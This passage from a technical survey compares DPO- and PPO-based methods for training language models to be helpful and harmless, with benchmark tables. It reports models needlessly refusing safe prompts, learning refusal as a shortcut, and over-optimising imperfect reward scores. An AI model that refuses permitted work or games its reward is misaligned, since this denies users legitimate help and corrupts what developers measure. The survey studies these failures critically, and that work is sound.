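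The same study ran a comparison with SACPO on XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones (such as how to kill someone in a video game) and 200 unsafe prompts. GPT-5.1 judged the answers.

| Method | Refusals of safe prompts | Harmless answers to unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness | 0% | 14.5% |
| DPO on helpfulness, unsafe winners removed | 0.4% | 26.5% |
| DPO on harmlessness | 4.0% | 81.5% |
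| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SACPO | 2.4% | 86.0% |
| P-SACPO | 1.2% | 84.5% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

SACPO gave 28 harmful answers to the 200 unsafe prompts, and SafeDPO gave none. But SafeDPO fully or partly refused 31 of the 250 safe prompts, compared with 6 for SACPO. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the SACPO models were the released versions and hadn't gone through the same initial fine-tuning. That alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference, though.

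The refusals of safe questions are better explained by the network generalising from the words in dangerous prompts, and by a loss that keeps pushing safe and unsafe answers apart. Kim and colleagues instead attribute the refusals to the hard constraint, which they say makes the model cautious in borderline cases. But the closed form gives no reason to refuse a safe question. A helpful answer about a video game is as safe as a refusal, so only the helpfulness score should separate them.

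### Changing the update

Other methods keep the labels unchanged and change how the two losses combine at each training step. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* that a step along the weighted gradient can make the less important objective worse. Their method, RACO, searches for a nearby direction that improves both.

Suppose a model has two parameters. Objective 1 has weight 0.8 and gradient g₁ = (1, 0), and objective 2 has weight 0.2 and gradient g₂ = (−0.6, 0.8). The weighted gradient is g₀ = (0.68, 0.16). Its inner product with g₂ is −0.28, so a small step against g₀ lowers the first loss but raises the second.

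RACO builds on an older method, conflict-averse gradient descent, which adds a correction to g₀. The correction has length c · ‖g₀‖ and points along a mixture p₁ · g₁ + p₂ · g₂, with p₁ and p₂ chosen to help whichever objective would otherwise improve least. Here the correction points entirely along g₂. With c = 0.4, the update's inner product with g₂ rises from −0.28 to about zero, so the second loss stops getting worse. With c = 0.7 it rises to 0.21 and both losses fall, but objective 1 improves more slowly because the inner product with g₁ drops from 0.68 to 0.39.

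Chen and colleagues found that the correction often favoured the less important objective too strongly, so they cap each pᵢ at the developer's weight wᵢ. If p = (0.3, 0.7) and the weights are again 0.8 and 0.2, the capped values are (0.3, 0.2), and objective 2's share of the correction falls from 70% to 40%. The cap has no effect in the example above, however, because p = (0, 1) becomes (0, 0.2) and the algorithm then rescales the correction to its original length.

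Any limit point of RACO is provably a critical point of the ordinary weighted loss, so in theory RACO optimises for the same compromise as loss weighting. It may still arrive at a different critical point or reach a good one sooner, which can matter when training stops early. RACO can't improve both objectives on a single pair with opposite labels, because the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. Any joint improvement has to come from the rest of the batch. The nearly perpendicular gradients that Bhandari and colleagues measured in sequential training would leave RACO little conflict to remove.

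The summarisation test used 92,858 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, each labelled with a human judgement of quality and an automatic preference for the shorter summary. The two labels conflicted in 60% of the pairs, where the better summary was the longer one. The baselines were loss weighting and AMoPO, another offline method that combines several preference losses. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, all three methods improved Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's preferences between summaries on quality, but only RACO also improved them on conciseness. RACO also had the best Pareto front across five weights, both on this model and on Qwen3 4B.

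On BeaverTails the results were more mixed. Chen and colleagues trained instruction-tuned and base versions of Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B, and GPT-5.1, instructed to put harmlessness first, compared their answers. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, RACO won all eight comparisons with the two baselines, with win rates of 53% to 77%. At 0.5 it lost three of the eight, none by more than three points. At 0.2 its win rates included 79% and 43%. Chen and colleagues attribute the losses to the judge's emphasis on harmlessness, because the baselines gained harmlessness in those cases by giving up much more helpfulness. The published win rates are all multiples of 1/166, which would fit 83 prompts with ties counted as half a win. If so, the standard error is about 5 points, and several of the narrower wins and losses are uncertain.

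### Setting a floor for the other objective

*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (MOPO) goes back to a constraint. The developer names a primary objective and sets lower limits for the others. Unlike SACPO, MOPO doesn't use Bradley-Terry scores. Let p(y) be the probability that answer y beats a typical alternative on the primary objective and q(y) the same probability for a secondary one. With τ as the KL coefficient, the ideal policy gives each answer the weight

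π_ref(y) · exp([p(y) + λ · q(y)]/τ)

before rescaling. As in Safe RLHF, λ adjusts during training. MOPO estimates performance on the secondary objective offline by reweighting the answers in the dataset, and then trains the policy to imitate the answers with the highest weights.

Two additions make the method more practical. Estimates of q from a finite dataset may be too high, so MOPO uses a pessimistic version that gives more weight to answers that do poorly on the secondary objective. Because nobody knows which limits are achievable, the algorithm also regularly resets each limit to a fixed fraction of what a recent policy achieved. This removes the need to search for a limit but weakens the guarantee. With a fraction of 0.9, a secondary objective that falls to its limit after each of three resets could lose 27% of its original level.

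The paper's toy example shows the reason for adding a constraint. Prompts and answers are numbers between 0 and 1, and both reward functions are known, so the true Pareto front is known too. Ordinary DPO, trained on pairs where both objectives agree, had no examples of conflict between them. DPO trained on labels from a weighted sum of the rewards favoured that particular weighting. Both methods missed large parts of the front, while direct constrained optimisation came close to it.

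On language models the gains were smaller. In a test on HH-RLHF prompts, separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness graded the answers, with these normalised results over five runs:

| Method | phi-1.5: helpful / harmless | OpenChat 3.5: helpful / harmless |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on agreeing pairs | 0.22 / 0.19 | 0.28 / 0.26 |
| MODPO | 0.21 / 0.20 | 0.35 / 0.33 |
| PARM | 0.28 / 0.24 | 0.38 / 0.37 |
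| MOPO | 0.29 / 0.26 | 0.43 / 0.41 |

PARM uses a single reward model conditioned on the user's preferences. On phi-1.5, MOPO's lead over PARM is well within one standard deviation. In the three-objective test with Zephyr 7B, MOPO had the highest helpfulness (0.39) and humour (0.22) scores of the multi-objective methods, but its harmlessness score of 0.17 was below PARM's 0.23.

### Refusal as a shortcut

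A short refusal is a safe answer to almost any question. If harmlessness pairs come only from dangerous prompts, a model can fit most of them by learning to refuse, without learning what makes an answer harmful. Huang and colleagues, in their paper on the "safety-helpfulness ceiling", argue that training on separate datasets encourages this shortcut. No example rewards both helpfulness and harmlessness, so a model can use refusal templates whenever a prompt looks like the safety data.

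To see what a model can produce for each kind of prompt, they sampled 16, 32 and 64 answers to each prompt in two datasets and had other language models grade them. On prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, over 30% of the answers got the lowest of five helpfulness scores, and drawing more samples didn't help. They then used the best and worst of these answers as DPO pairs to train a version of Llama 3. In the table, harmlessness is the share of harmless answers to attacks, and helpfulness is the win rate against the starting model on ordinary requests.

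| Training | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| DPO on safety only | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| DPO on helpfulness only | 30.0% | 68.3% |
| In sequence, 16 samples per prompt | 99.8% | 39.6% |
| In sequence, 64 samples per prompt | 97.5% | 46.4% |
| Mixed in one run, 16 samples per prompt | 99.5% | 54.4% |
| Mixed in one run, 64 samples per prompt | 99.4% | 54.3% |

The mixed run was about as harmless as training on the objectives in sequence and scored 8 to 15 points higher on helpfulness, but it was still 14 points less helpful than the helpfulness-only model. Huang and colleagues conclude that the prompts limit how helpful the model can be, because a purely dangerous question rarely has an answer that is both safe and very helpful.

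This is plausible, though the evidence for refusal templates is indirect. Low helpfulness scores on dangerous prompts are partly unavoidable, and they don't show that the model uses a template to refuse. The drop in helpfulness on ordinary requests is stronger evidence, since a safe answer to those is usually a helpful one.

MORA's remedy is to rewrite the prompts. It finds safety prompts that the model answers unhelpfully on average, and another language model merges each with a different kind of request. As an invented example, a question about forging a signature might become one about how banks detect forgeries and how customers can protect themselves. The model in training answers several versions of the new prompt. MORA keeps only the versions that draw both safe and unsafe answers, then picks the one with the largest gap in helpfulness between its best safe answer and its worst unsafe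 one. Those two answers become the preference pair.

Huang and colleagues replaced the pure safety data with 5,856 such examples. In a mixed run with UltraFeedback, the model reached 96.5% harmlessness and 79.1% helpfulness, compared with 56.2% and 71.1% for ordinary DPO on mixed data. In another test, they kept 10,000 ordinary safety pairs and added up to 5,000 merged ones. Helpfulness rose steadily to about 73%, while harmlessness stayed above 97%. The merged prompts may not be the only cause, because MORA's pairs also come from the model's own answers, while the competing methods used an existing set.

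### What Suan changes in the loss

Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, attribute the problem to the DPO loss. They object that, at the start of training, DPO weights every pair equally, even when the model already strongly prefers the safer answer. They also argue that DPO's built-in penalty is a poor substitute for the true KL divergence, so both answers in a pair can become less likely. When they trained Gemma 2 with DPO and SafeDPO, the preferred answers became much less likely.

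Suan replaces the loss with two terms:

−log σ(log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_θ(y_l|x) + τ) + β · Σ log cosh(½ · log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)))

where the sum covers both answers and τ is a constant, set to 1 in the main tests. The first term compares the answers' probabilities directly, without the reference policy. If the model already favours the preferred answer by 3 in log probability, the pair's weight is only 0.02, and if it favours the wrong answer by 3, the weight is 0.88. The second term penalises *each* answer for becoming more or less likely than under the reference policy, whereas DPO looks only at the gap between them.

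The tests covered eight base models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, which were fine-tuned to follow instructions and then trained on PKU-SafeRLHF. The table shows averages over the eight models, calculated from the published scores. The attacks come from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and the safe prompts come from XSTest and the harder OR-Bench. A language model graded answers to ordinary AlpacaEval requests on a scale of 1 to 5.

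| Method | Successful attacks | Refusals, XSTest | Refusals, OR-Bench | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 39.6% | 4.2% | 1.9% | 4.31 |
| DPO | 4.8% | 25.3% | 31.7% | 3.93 |
| IPO | 26.3% | 7.1% | 4.0% | 4.30 |
| SafeDPO | 5.1% | 17.7% | 20.6% | 3.15 |
| Suan | 11.6% | 7.4% | 4.0% | 4.37 |

DPO and SafeDPO refused far too often and wrote worse answers to ordinary requests. SafeDPO's refusal rate on XSTest was similar to the 12.4% that Kim and colleagues measured, but the loss of quality was much larger than expected from their results. SafeDPO also cut Gemma 2's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 64% to 33%.

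Cherednichenko and Klypa claim that Suan is also safer, but their figures don't support this. More than twice as many HarmBench attacks succeeded against Suan as against DPO or SafeDPO, and attacks from the other three sets also succeeded more often against it on average. Suan is better described as a compromise that keeps most of the safety gain with few of the needless refusals. The comparison also favours Suan, because they tuned its settings partly on XSTest and AlpacaEval but ran the other methods with default settings.

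Length may explain part of the compromise. A long answer has a lower total probability than a short one, so a brief refusal usually counts as already preferred to a long harmful answer. Suan then gives the pair almost no weight, which would limit refusals but also weaken some of the protection against harmful answers.

### When one run is enough

A single run makes the most sense when the developer has both labels for the same pairs and knows all the objectives in advance. SafeDPO can then resolve each conflict directly, with no reward model and no λ to search for. It suits applications where a harmful answer is much worse than an unnecessary refusal. Where needless refusals are a serious problem, SACPO is the better compromise, based on its XSTest results. With either method, the training data should include safe prompts that look dangerous.

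A single run offers less when helpfulness and harmlessness are labelled in separate datasets. SafeDPO's rules can't be applied to HH-RLHF without extra safety labels. Mixing the datasets beat sequential training in Huang and colleagues' experiment, but they used only one model and data they had made themselves. In Plaut's experiment, a single run gave the same trade-off as two runs.

Two runs remain the natural choice for a model that somebody else has already made helpful, since its preference data may not be available. They also let a developer change λ by repeating only the harmlessness run, or add a third objective later with one more run. With a weighted loss or RACO, either change means retraining from the start on all the data.

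## Comparison with pipelines that train reward models

In theory, two DPO runs lead to the same policy as reinforcement learning against a helpfulness and a harmlessness reward model, provided λ is the same. But reinforcement learning trains on the policy's own answers, whereas standard DPO trains on a fixed set. Reinforcement learning also leaves the developer with separate reward models that can score any later answer. With standard DPO, the only scorer is the log ratio between two language models.

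### Early comparisons of DPO and PPO

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked why the leading chatbots of the time were trained with PPO while DPO often led academic benchmarks. In one experiment, they used the Safe RLHF data and Llama 2 7B. They merged the two labels for each pair into one, preferring the more helpful answer if both were safe and the safer answer otherwise. They trained one model on the merged labels directly with DPO and another with PPO, using a reward model. They graded the results with Dai and colleagues' reward and cost models, which they had not used in training. The helpfulness scores are relative to the released Safe RLHF model.

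| Starting model | Training | Helpfulness | Average cost | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on Alpaca data | None | −2.62 | 1.50 | 41.6% |
| | DPO | −4.19 | −0.97 | 55.4% |
| | PPO | +1.69 | −12.08 | 99.5% |
| Also fine-tuned on safe answers | DPO | −1.62 | −3.50 | 71.8% |
| | DPO, without pairs of two unsafe answers | +2.46 | −4.88 | 80.8% |
| | DPO, also without pairs of two safe answers | −2.86 | −6.82 | 95.8% |
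| | Iterative DPO, four rounds | −2.96 | −11.07 | 99.9% |
| | PPO | +4.47 | −12.33 | 99.6% |

In their summary, Xu and colleagues compare PPO, with a helpfulness score of +1.69 and a safety rate of 99.5%, with DPO, at −2.86 and 95.8%. The comparison is unfair because the starting models differ and the DPO variant was trained without the only pairs whose labels reflected helpfulness. But PPO also does better from the same starting model, where it scores +4.47 and 99.6% and no DPO variant comes close on both measures.

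The DPO variant trained without pairs in which both answers are unsafe follows the same three rules as SafeDPO, so it amounts to SafeDPO with no margin. Here, 80.8% of its answers were safe. Kim and colleagues report about 97% for SafeDPO with a margin and a similarly high rate without one. Differences in the starting model, settings and graders can therefore matter about as much as the choice between DPO and PPO.

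PPO's lead was smaller on HH-RLHF. GPT-4 rated PPO's answer better in 42% of comparisons and DPO's better in 30%, with ties in the rest.

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested more kinds of data. They started from Tülu 2 13B, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned to follow instructions, and trained it separately with DPO and PPO on five preference datasets. Their safety score combines XSTest with ToxiGen, a test for toxic text, and their overall score covers 11 benchmarks. Before this training, the model scored 91.8 on safety and 56.8 overall.

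| Preference data | Safety, DPO | Safety, PPO | Overall, DPO | Overall, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 67.3 | 79.4 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| StackExchange | 92.0 | 92.6 | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| HH-RLHF | 93.4 | 92.8 | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 93.3 | 92.6 | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 91.9 | 91.8 | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO overall. It did better on coding and reasoning but 2.5 points worse on truthfulness. Its average lead of 2.3 points on safety comes almost entirely from the data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers. On the other four datasets, its safety score was on average 0.2 points below DPO's. The Arena votes seem to favour unsafe answers, and both methods learned this preference, although PPO lost only half as much safety as DPO.

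The data mattered far more than the algorithm. Across 14 datasets, the overall score after DPO ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. Datasets with a separate score for each quality gave especially good results. HelpSteer, with 9,270 pairs, gave about the same result as the full HH-RLHF set, with 158,530 pairs.

### Safety comparisons since 2025

Kim and colleagues tested safety more directly in their SafeDPO study. They retrained Safe RLHF from the same fine-tuned model as their DPO variants, so the starting point can't explain the differences. In the XSTest results reported earlier, the model trained with DPO on harmlessness alone came close to Safe RLHF. It gave six fewer harmless answers to the 200 unsafe prompts and refused two more of the 250 safe ones.

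So PPO's large lead in Xu and colleagues' experiment did not reappear. One possible reason is tuning, since Kim and colleagues followed the original Safe RLHF recipe, while Xu and colleagues had worked on improving PPO.

More recent evidence suggests that reinforcement learning also misses the theoretical optimum, which is the highest average reward a policy can reach at a given KL divergence from the reference policy. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) measures how close several methods come to this limit on summarisation and on safety with BeaverTails prompts. PPO fell short even after an extensive search over settings. GRPO also fell short. It replaces the critic by comparing each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt.

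Best-of-N sampling came close to the limit without training the policy. The model writes N answers to each prompt, and the reward model picks the best. If no two answers have the same score, the resulting KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 1.8 for N = 16. But the model then has to generate N answers for every request. The study left out DPO because it has no explicit reward model, so its results don't show which of the two approaches is better.

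### Scoring new answers

After training, a reward model can still be used to score answers that no annotator has seen, filter samples, and check whether later training has reduced helpfulness or harmlessness. DPO's implicit reward can in principle be used in the same ways, but it appears less reliable on unfamiliar answers.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained implicit and explicit reward models on the same preference pairs, using three language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. On new pairs from the training dataset, the two were about equally accurate, with the explicit reward model ahead in 52% of experiments. On pairs from other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in over 90% of experiments. Its average lead was 3 percentage points and its largest was 7.

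Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace this gap to how each type of reward model computes its score. An explicit reward model applies weights to the network's hidden state at the end of the answer. Answers with similar meanings tend to have similar hidden states, so training on one also changes the score of the other. The implicit reward instead sums log ratios for individual tokens. Training a model to prefer "I can't help with that" may therefore leave the score of "I won't explain how to do this" unchanged or even lower it.

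In experiments with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, explicit reward models ranked answers with new wording or in another language better than implicit rewards did. Implicit rewards did as well or better on mathematics and code, which differed from the training data. The training data was UltraFeedback, so the size of the effect for harmlessness is unknown, but it could matter because the same dangerous content can appear in many wordings and languages.

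Recognising good answers evidently doesn't require being able to write them. This counts against another explanation for the gap, which is that a DPO model has to learn to do both. Razin and colleagues tested this explanation on the problem of finding a route through a graph that visits every point once and returns to the start. The DPO model's implicit reward picked the valid route 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward model, even though the DPO model couldn't write a single valid route.

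Explicit reward models also have limits. Ivison and colleagues found that PPO with their 13B reward model gave worse results in mathematics when it used prompts from outside the reward model's training dataset.

The implicit reward equals the score minus β · log Z(x), which varies between prompts and is hard to compute. The implicit reward can therefore rank answers to the same prompt, but in filtering or monitoring, a fixed threshold such as "keep everything above 2" would mean something different for each prompt. A reward model trained only on comparisons isn't guaranteed to have the same zero point for every prompt either, though Safe RLHF's cost model is.

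A policy can't use its own implicit reward to check its quality. Averaged over the policy's own answers, this reward is

E[β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))] = β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

which is never negative and grows as the policy moves away from the reference. A model that has drifted into garbled text would therefore give itself a high average score.

In stepwise alignment, however, the frozen models from the first run can be used to track helpfulness during the second. In the three-answer example with λ = 1, the average log ratio between the helpfulness-trained policy and the original reference falls by about 0.75 during the harmlessness run, matching the fall in the true helpfulness score from 1.74 to 0.99. Real scores would be less exact, and the check needs two frozen language models, whereas an explicit reward model would be a single network.

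### Over-optimisation with and without a reward model

A policy that maximises an imperfect score will favour answers whose scores are too high. Suppose a model writes 16 equally good answers, and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of one point. The highest-scoring answer will be about 1.8 points above the average purely because of error. As training continues, the score can keep rising while the answers get worse, which is called *over-optimisation*. For harmlessness, an obvious risk is a reward model that gives high scores to any refusal.

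DPO has the same problem even though it doesn't train a reward model. Xu and colleagues prove that any policy obtained by fitting a reward model and optimising exactly against it also minimises the DPO loss. DPO can therefore reach every policy that exploits a mistaken score, and some that the KL penalty would rule out in reinforcement learning.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found consistent over-optimisation with the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses in models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Quality typically rises and then falls as these methods move a policy away from its reference, according to *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025). *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) notes that the decline is often clearer in smaller models.

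SACPO's sweep over λ fits this pattern, since the λ = 10 model was less helpful than the λ = 4 model and no safer. The DPO loss can't show where quality peaks, so a developer has to save several versions of the model during each run and test their answers.

The point at which performance peaks also depends on the test. When Ivison and colleagues continued PPO training, scores on AlpacaEval kept improving while scores for school mathematics and following precise instructions fell. A developer who watched only a general helpfulness score would have stopped too late. The tests for the second run of stepwise alignment should therefore cover ordinary requests as well as attacks.

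### Training DPO on fresh answers

DPO can also train on new answers from the model itself. Online DPO samples them throughout training, and *iterative* DPO does so in rounds:

1. The current model writes several answers to each prompt.
2. A reward model or another language model scores them.
3. A high-scoring and a low-scoring answer form a preference pair.
4. DPO trains on these pairs, usually with the latest model as the reference, and the next round begins.

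The new pairs contain the model's current mistakes, including any that appeared in the previous round. Online versions of DPO and related losses can still over-optimise, but *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* cites evidence that they achieve better quality than offline versions for the same KL divergence.

In Xu and colleagues' safety experiment, iterative DPO gave 86.7% safe answers after the first round and 99.9% after the third. It matched PPO on safety, but its helpfulness score stayed around −3. On HH-RLHF, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers in 36% of comparisons and iterative DPO's in 28%, a narrower lead than PPO had over ordinary DPO.

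Changing the reference in every round also weakens the KL penalty. By the same reasoning as in Theorem 1, if k rounds each reach the optimum for the same score s, the final policy is

π_k(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(k · s(x,y)/β)

Four rounds with β = 0.1 then have the same target as one run with β = 0.025. This may partly explain why safety approached 100% without a gain in helpfulness, since the merged label put safety first. A developer can limit the effect by raising β or keeping the original reference.

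The quality of the labels matters as well. Lin and colleagues ran ordinary DPO on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, followed by two rounds of iterative DPO. They compared two sources for the new labels, an explicit reward model and the DPO model's implicit reward. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, adjusted for answer length.

| Source of new labels | Start | After DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 |
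|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward model | 5.88% | 10.09% | 13.56% | 13.86% |
| Implicit reward | 5.88% | 10.09% | 11.02% | 11.13% |

The gain from the two extra rounds was more than three times as large with the explicit reward model as without it. The experiment used one small model and measured only instruction-following.

Accurate labels don't always make iterative DPO as good as PPO. In Xu and colleagues' programming tests, automatic checks showed whether each program worked, so the labels were nearly perfect. The initial 34B model solved 38.6% of introductory problems. Iterative DPO lowered the rate to 34.2%, while PPO raised it to 44.4%. But the model often failed to write any correct program, and the researchers then used a solution from the dataset as the preferred answer, so in many pairs only the rejected answer was newly generated by the model.

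The same idea works for a second objective. A developer could sample answers from the helpfulness-trained model, label them with a safety classifier, and run DPO with the helpfulness-trained model as the reference. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues did something similar, pairing a model's own unsafe answers with safe ones from another model. The pairs still need a clear contrast, because pairing two similar refusals can lead to the likelihood displacement described earlier.

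These hybrids keep DPO's simple loss and need no critic. Scoring can also finish before training begins, so the reward model doesn't have to share memory with the policy. But sampling and scoring take time, and mistakes in the reward model again affect the result.

### Cost, upkeep and constraints

Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that newer reinforcement learning methods, including GRPO, don't use PPO's critic. Removing both critics from Safe RLHF would reduce the number of networks in memory from six to four, and the memory they need from 84 to 56 gigabytes for 7B models. DPO still needs only two networks, and it avoids having to generate answers during training, a step that is usually slow. Ivison and colleagues didn't measure the difference in compute, but Zhou and colleagues' MODPO runs took less than a third of the GPU time of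 their reinforcement learning baseline.

PPO also needs more careful setup. In Xu and colleagues' programming tests, PPO with a small batch reduced the 34B model's success rate from 38.6% to 18.0%. With larger batches, rescaled advantages (how much better each answer did than predicted) and a slowly updated reference model, PPO raised the success rate instead. On HH-RLHF, the same changes made little difference. Ivison and colleagues saw a similar failure when they added mathematics and coding prompts to PPO training of a Llama 3 8B model. The model's overall score was 65.8 without these prompts and 58.9 with them, compared with 61.3 before PPO.

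DPO has fewer settings to get wrong, but it depends heavily on its data. *CompassDPO* (2026) warns that unstable or conflicting updates can make a model's safety depend on patterns in the training set. Its method weakens updates that go against the general direction of safety training and limits the influence of extreme examples in each batch. In training on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, the method gave the best overall results among DPO-type methods across four starting models.

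Direct preference optimisation and reward-model pipelines can use the same preference pairs, but reinforcement learning can also use prompts that have no labelled answers. Ivison and colleagues trained on prompts from a benchmark of school-level word problems, with a 70B reward model as the judge, and the success rate on that benchmark rose from 46% to 62%. Unlabelled prompts could be just as useful in safety training, where they could include new attacks or harmless questions that look dangerous, provided the reward model judges these unfamiliar cases correctly.

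The routes also differ in how much work a later change requires:

| Change | Stepwise DPO | Reward-model pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Different λ | Repeat the second run | Repeat reinforcement learning |
| Additional objective | Add one run on the new pairs | Fit one reward model, then repeat reinforcement learning |
| Better helpfulness labels, with helpfulness first | Repeat both runs | Refit one reward model, then repeat reinforcement learning |
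| Different starting model | Repeat both runs | Keep the reward models and repeat reinforcement learning |

DPO needs the fewest resources to add an objective, but the new training run doesn't directly check the older objectives unless the developer adds a margin or replays old data. In reinforcement learning, the old reward models can score every new answer during training. They can also filter answers when the language model is in use. A larger reward model may help more with filtering than with training. When Ivison and colleagues replaced a 13B reward model with a 70B one, the gain from choosing the best of 16 answers rose from 5.8 to 10.3 points, but the overall score after PPO rose by only 0.6 points, and the safety score rose from 91.8 to 91.9.

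A cost model makes an explicit limit on harm easier to enforce, because it lets Safe RLHF adjust the multiplier λ during training. However, Agnihotri (2025) warns in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* that methods with such an adjustable multiplier often oscillate or meet their constraints poorly.

### How far to trust the head-to-head results

Wachi et al., Zhou et al. and Lou et al. each report that their DPO-based method beats reinforcement learning baselines. Each group tested its own method, mostly on models of about 7 billion parameters. Some of these claims are better supported than others.

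Wachi and colleagues compared SACPO with a released Safe RLHF model instead of retraining one, so the settings and the amount of tuning may have differed. Zhou and colleagues ran their own reinforcement learning baseline, which is a better comparison. But PPO is so sensitive to its settings that beating one implementation doesn't show DPO is better in general. For SPO, GPT-4's safety ratings also depended on the quality of the language, and the main training data contained added refusals.

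The choice of judge can reverse a ranking, as it did for Safe RLHF and SACPO in Peng and colleagues' tests on Alpaca. Kim and colleagues, like Wachi and colleagues, warn that GPT-4 may favour safer answers even when rating helpfulness.

The small number of prompts is another limitation. On the unsafe XSTest prompts, SACPO led Safe RLHF by only three answers out of 200, and a difference that small would need about 4,500 independent prompts per model to reach two standard errors. The starting model can also matter much more than the method, as the gap between Llama 3 and Mistral in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* showed.

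The evidence supports the claim that DPO-based methods can match the original Safe RLHF recipe on small models with less computation. It doesn't show that they beat well-tuned reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that well-tuned reinforcement learning does better, although they trained DPO on a single merged label instead of running it once per objective. A stronger test would be to train stepwise DPO and a tuned two-reward pipeline from the same starting model, then have people judge their answers to separate sets of ordinary and dangerous prompts.

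### What developers have used

Developers have used both approaches. Xu and colleagues say ChatGPT and Claude were trained with PPO. Ivison and colleagues list Tülu 2, Zephyr and Mixtral-Instruct among the strong open models trained with DPO. The makers of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 also used DPO.

These examples date from 2024 or earlier, so they don't show whether developers in 2026 mostly run DPO separately for each objective, on mixed data or as a stage before reinforcement learning. Using DPO also doesn't mean that a developer trained one objective at a time. Ivison and colleagues' best DPO model, for instance, came from a single run on UltraFeedback, with each answer's scores for several qualities averaged into one. They recommended PPO with a large reward model for the best overall performance.
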